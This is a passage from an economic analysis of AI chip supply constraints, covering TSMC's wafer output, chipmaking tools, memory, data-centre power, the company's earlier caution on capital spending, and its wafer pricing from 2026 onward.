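Chiam and colleagues described data-centre power as a constraint of the earlier boom and said the industry had moved into a "silicon shortage phase" by March 2026. They found that rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper processors were still rising, although the chips were almost two generations old, and that every smaller cloud company they contacted was sold out. This shows that working AI chips were scarce but not why, because a shortage of power to run new processors would also raise the rent on old ones.

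In January, Wei told analysts that cloud companies had planned their power supply years ahead and considered TSMC's chips the bottleneck. He still listed power among the industry's bottlenecks in June, according to Chen, but by October TSMC's own checks at American data centres had reassured him. Those checks are better evidence than the cloud companies' assurances, since companies that want more chips have a reason to tell their supplier they have enough power.

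The power AI chips need is growing very quickly. Dylan Patel's estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt is for Nvidia's Rubin, but it gives a rough idea of the total. If AI takes about 1.1 million N3 wafers in 2026 and 2.1 million in 2027, the processors made from them would need about 20 and 38 gigawatts, respectively. Data-centre developers would have to add nearly twice as much power for the 2027 wafers as for the 2026 wafers, and if they fell short, processors would sit in storage. Because chips take time to make and install, most of the power for the 2027 wafers would be needed in late 2027 and 2028.

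### Which limit is tightest in which year?

The tightest limit changes from year to year because tools, buildings and power plants take different amounts of time to add.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | Cleanrooms, then tools | Tools | Tools, possibly cleanrooms |
| Finished AI processors | Wafers, with memory close behind | Wafers or memory | Memory, wafers or substrates |
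| AI processors in use | Finished processors | Finished processors, possibly power | Uncertain, with power more likely than before |

The entries for 2026 have the best support. Most of the AI chips finished that year came from tools that TSMC received in 2025 or earlier. The late tools Wei complained about in December will mostly reduce chip supply in 2027, so his remark is stronger evidence about that year than about 2026.

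There is a strong case that tools will be the tightest limit on TSMC's output in 2027. New cleanrooms are opening, ASML expects to fall short of demand, and many other tools take a year or more to arrive. Whether tools are also the tightest limit on finished processors depends mainly on how much HBM the memory makers can produce.

The outlook for 2028 is much less certain. Applied is hiring and training enough people to be able to double its quarterly output of tools from its summer 2026 level by then. In one quarter it added more than 1,500 people in manufacturing and customer support. It has also nearly doubled its factory space over several years and plans another expansion for 2030. If ASML carries out its most ambitious plan, the scanners it ships in 2028 will add about twice as much wafer capacity as those it ships in 2026. The two planned increases are roughly proportional, and a fab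 needs both companies' machines. But customers had announced more than ten new fab projects in the quarter before Applied described its plan, so demand for tools may keep growing as fast as supply.

### Was TSMC too cautious?

Chiam and colleagues trace the wafer shortage partly to TSMC's own decisions and say the company was "caught flat-footed". The AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

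| Year | TSMC's capex (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 36.3 |
| 2023 | 30.4 |
| 2024 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 40.9 |

If TSMC had kept spending at the 2022 level, it would have invested about $12 billion more over the next two years. A fab started in 2023 would have been ready around 2025 or 2026, when TSMC badly needed space. Earlier orders would also have given toolmakers a reason to expand sooner.

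TSMC had good reasons to hold back at the time. Its sales fell by about 9 percent in dollars in 2023 as demand for phones and computers weakened, and AI processors for servers brought in only about 6 percent of its revenue in the middle of that year. The first version of N3 had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered, according to Chiam and colleagues, and most early demand for N3 came from phones and PCs. An idle fab is also expensive, because a chipmaker pays for the building and tools whether or not it uses them.

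Wei was still worried in January 2026, when TSMC announced its much larger budget. He told analysts he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing so much carelessly would be a disaster for the company.

The criticism is right about one cause of the shortage, but it relies on hindsight. The toolmakers' suppliers made the same judgment in 2026, when they hesitated to build factories for a boom that might end. The criticism also weakens Wei's joke in Arizona, because a toolmaker could say that TSMC's orders in 2023 and 2024 gave it little reason to prepare for 2026.

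### Sales and prices

Chip output can keep growing even when something limits it. TSMC's sales in July were 44.7 percent higher than a year earlier, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn. Even if TSMC had charged 15 percent more for every wafer, that would leave growth of about 26 percent, which must have come from selling more wafers or more advanced ones. Sales of chips for high-performance computing, which include AI processors, grew by about 20 percent between the second and third quarters.

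Demand has grown even faster. In June, Wei told shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could satisfy its customers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). He also said TSMC would keep its prices stable.

Other reports suggest that prices are rising anyway. About a week later, TechNode reported an N3 increase of up to 15 percent, citing supply-chain sources. At the end of August, Wallstreetcn asked in a headline whether TSMC would follow Samsung and charge 10 to 15 percent more for all its processes. Both reports are weaker evidence than a public statement by the chief executive, but Wei was speaking about a sensitive subject, and by "stable" he may have meant gradual increases rather than sudden ones.

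Demand goes unmet partly because TSMC holds its prices down. If it charged as much as customers would pay, some would drop out and the queue would disappear, though TSMC would make no more chips. A 15 percent increase would be far too small to do this. Press reports put the price of an N3 wafer at around 20,000 dollars. At 6.4 Rubin processors per wafer, the increase would add less than 500 dollars to the cost of a processor that sells for tens of thousands. AI companies would hardly notice, but phone makers have much thinner margins and might buy fewer wafers, which would leave more for AI.
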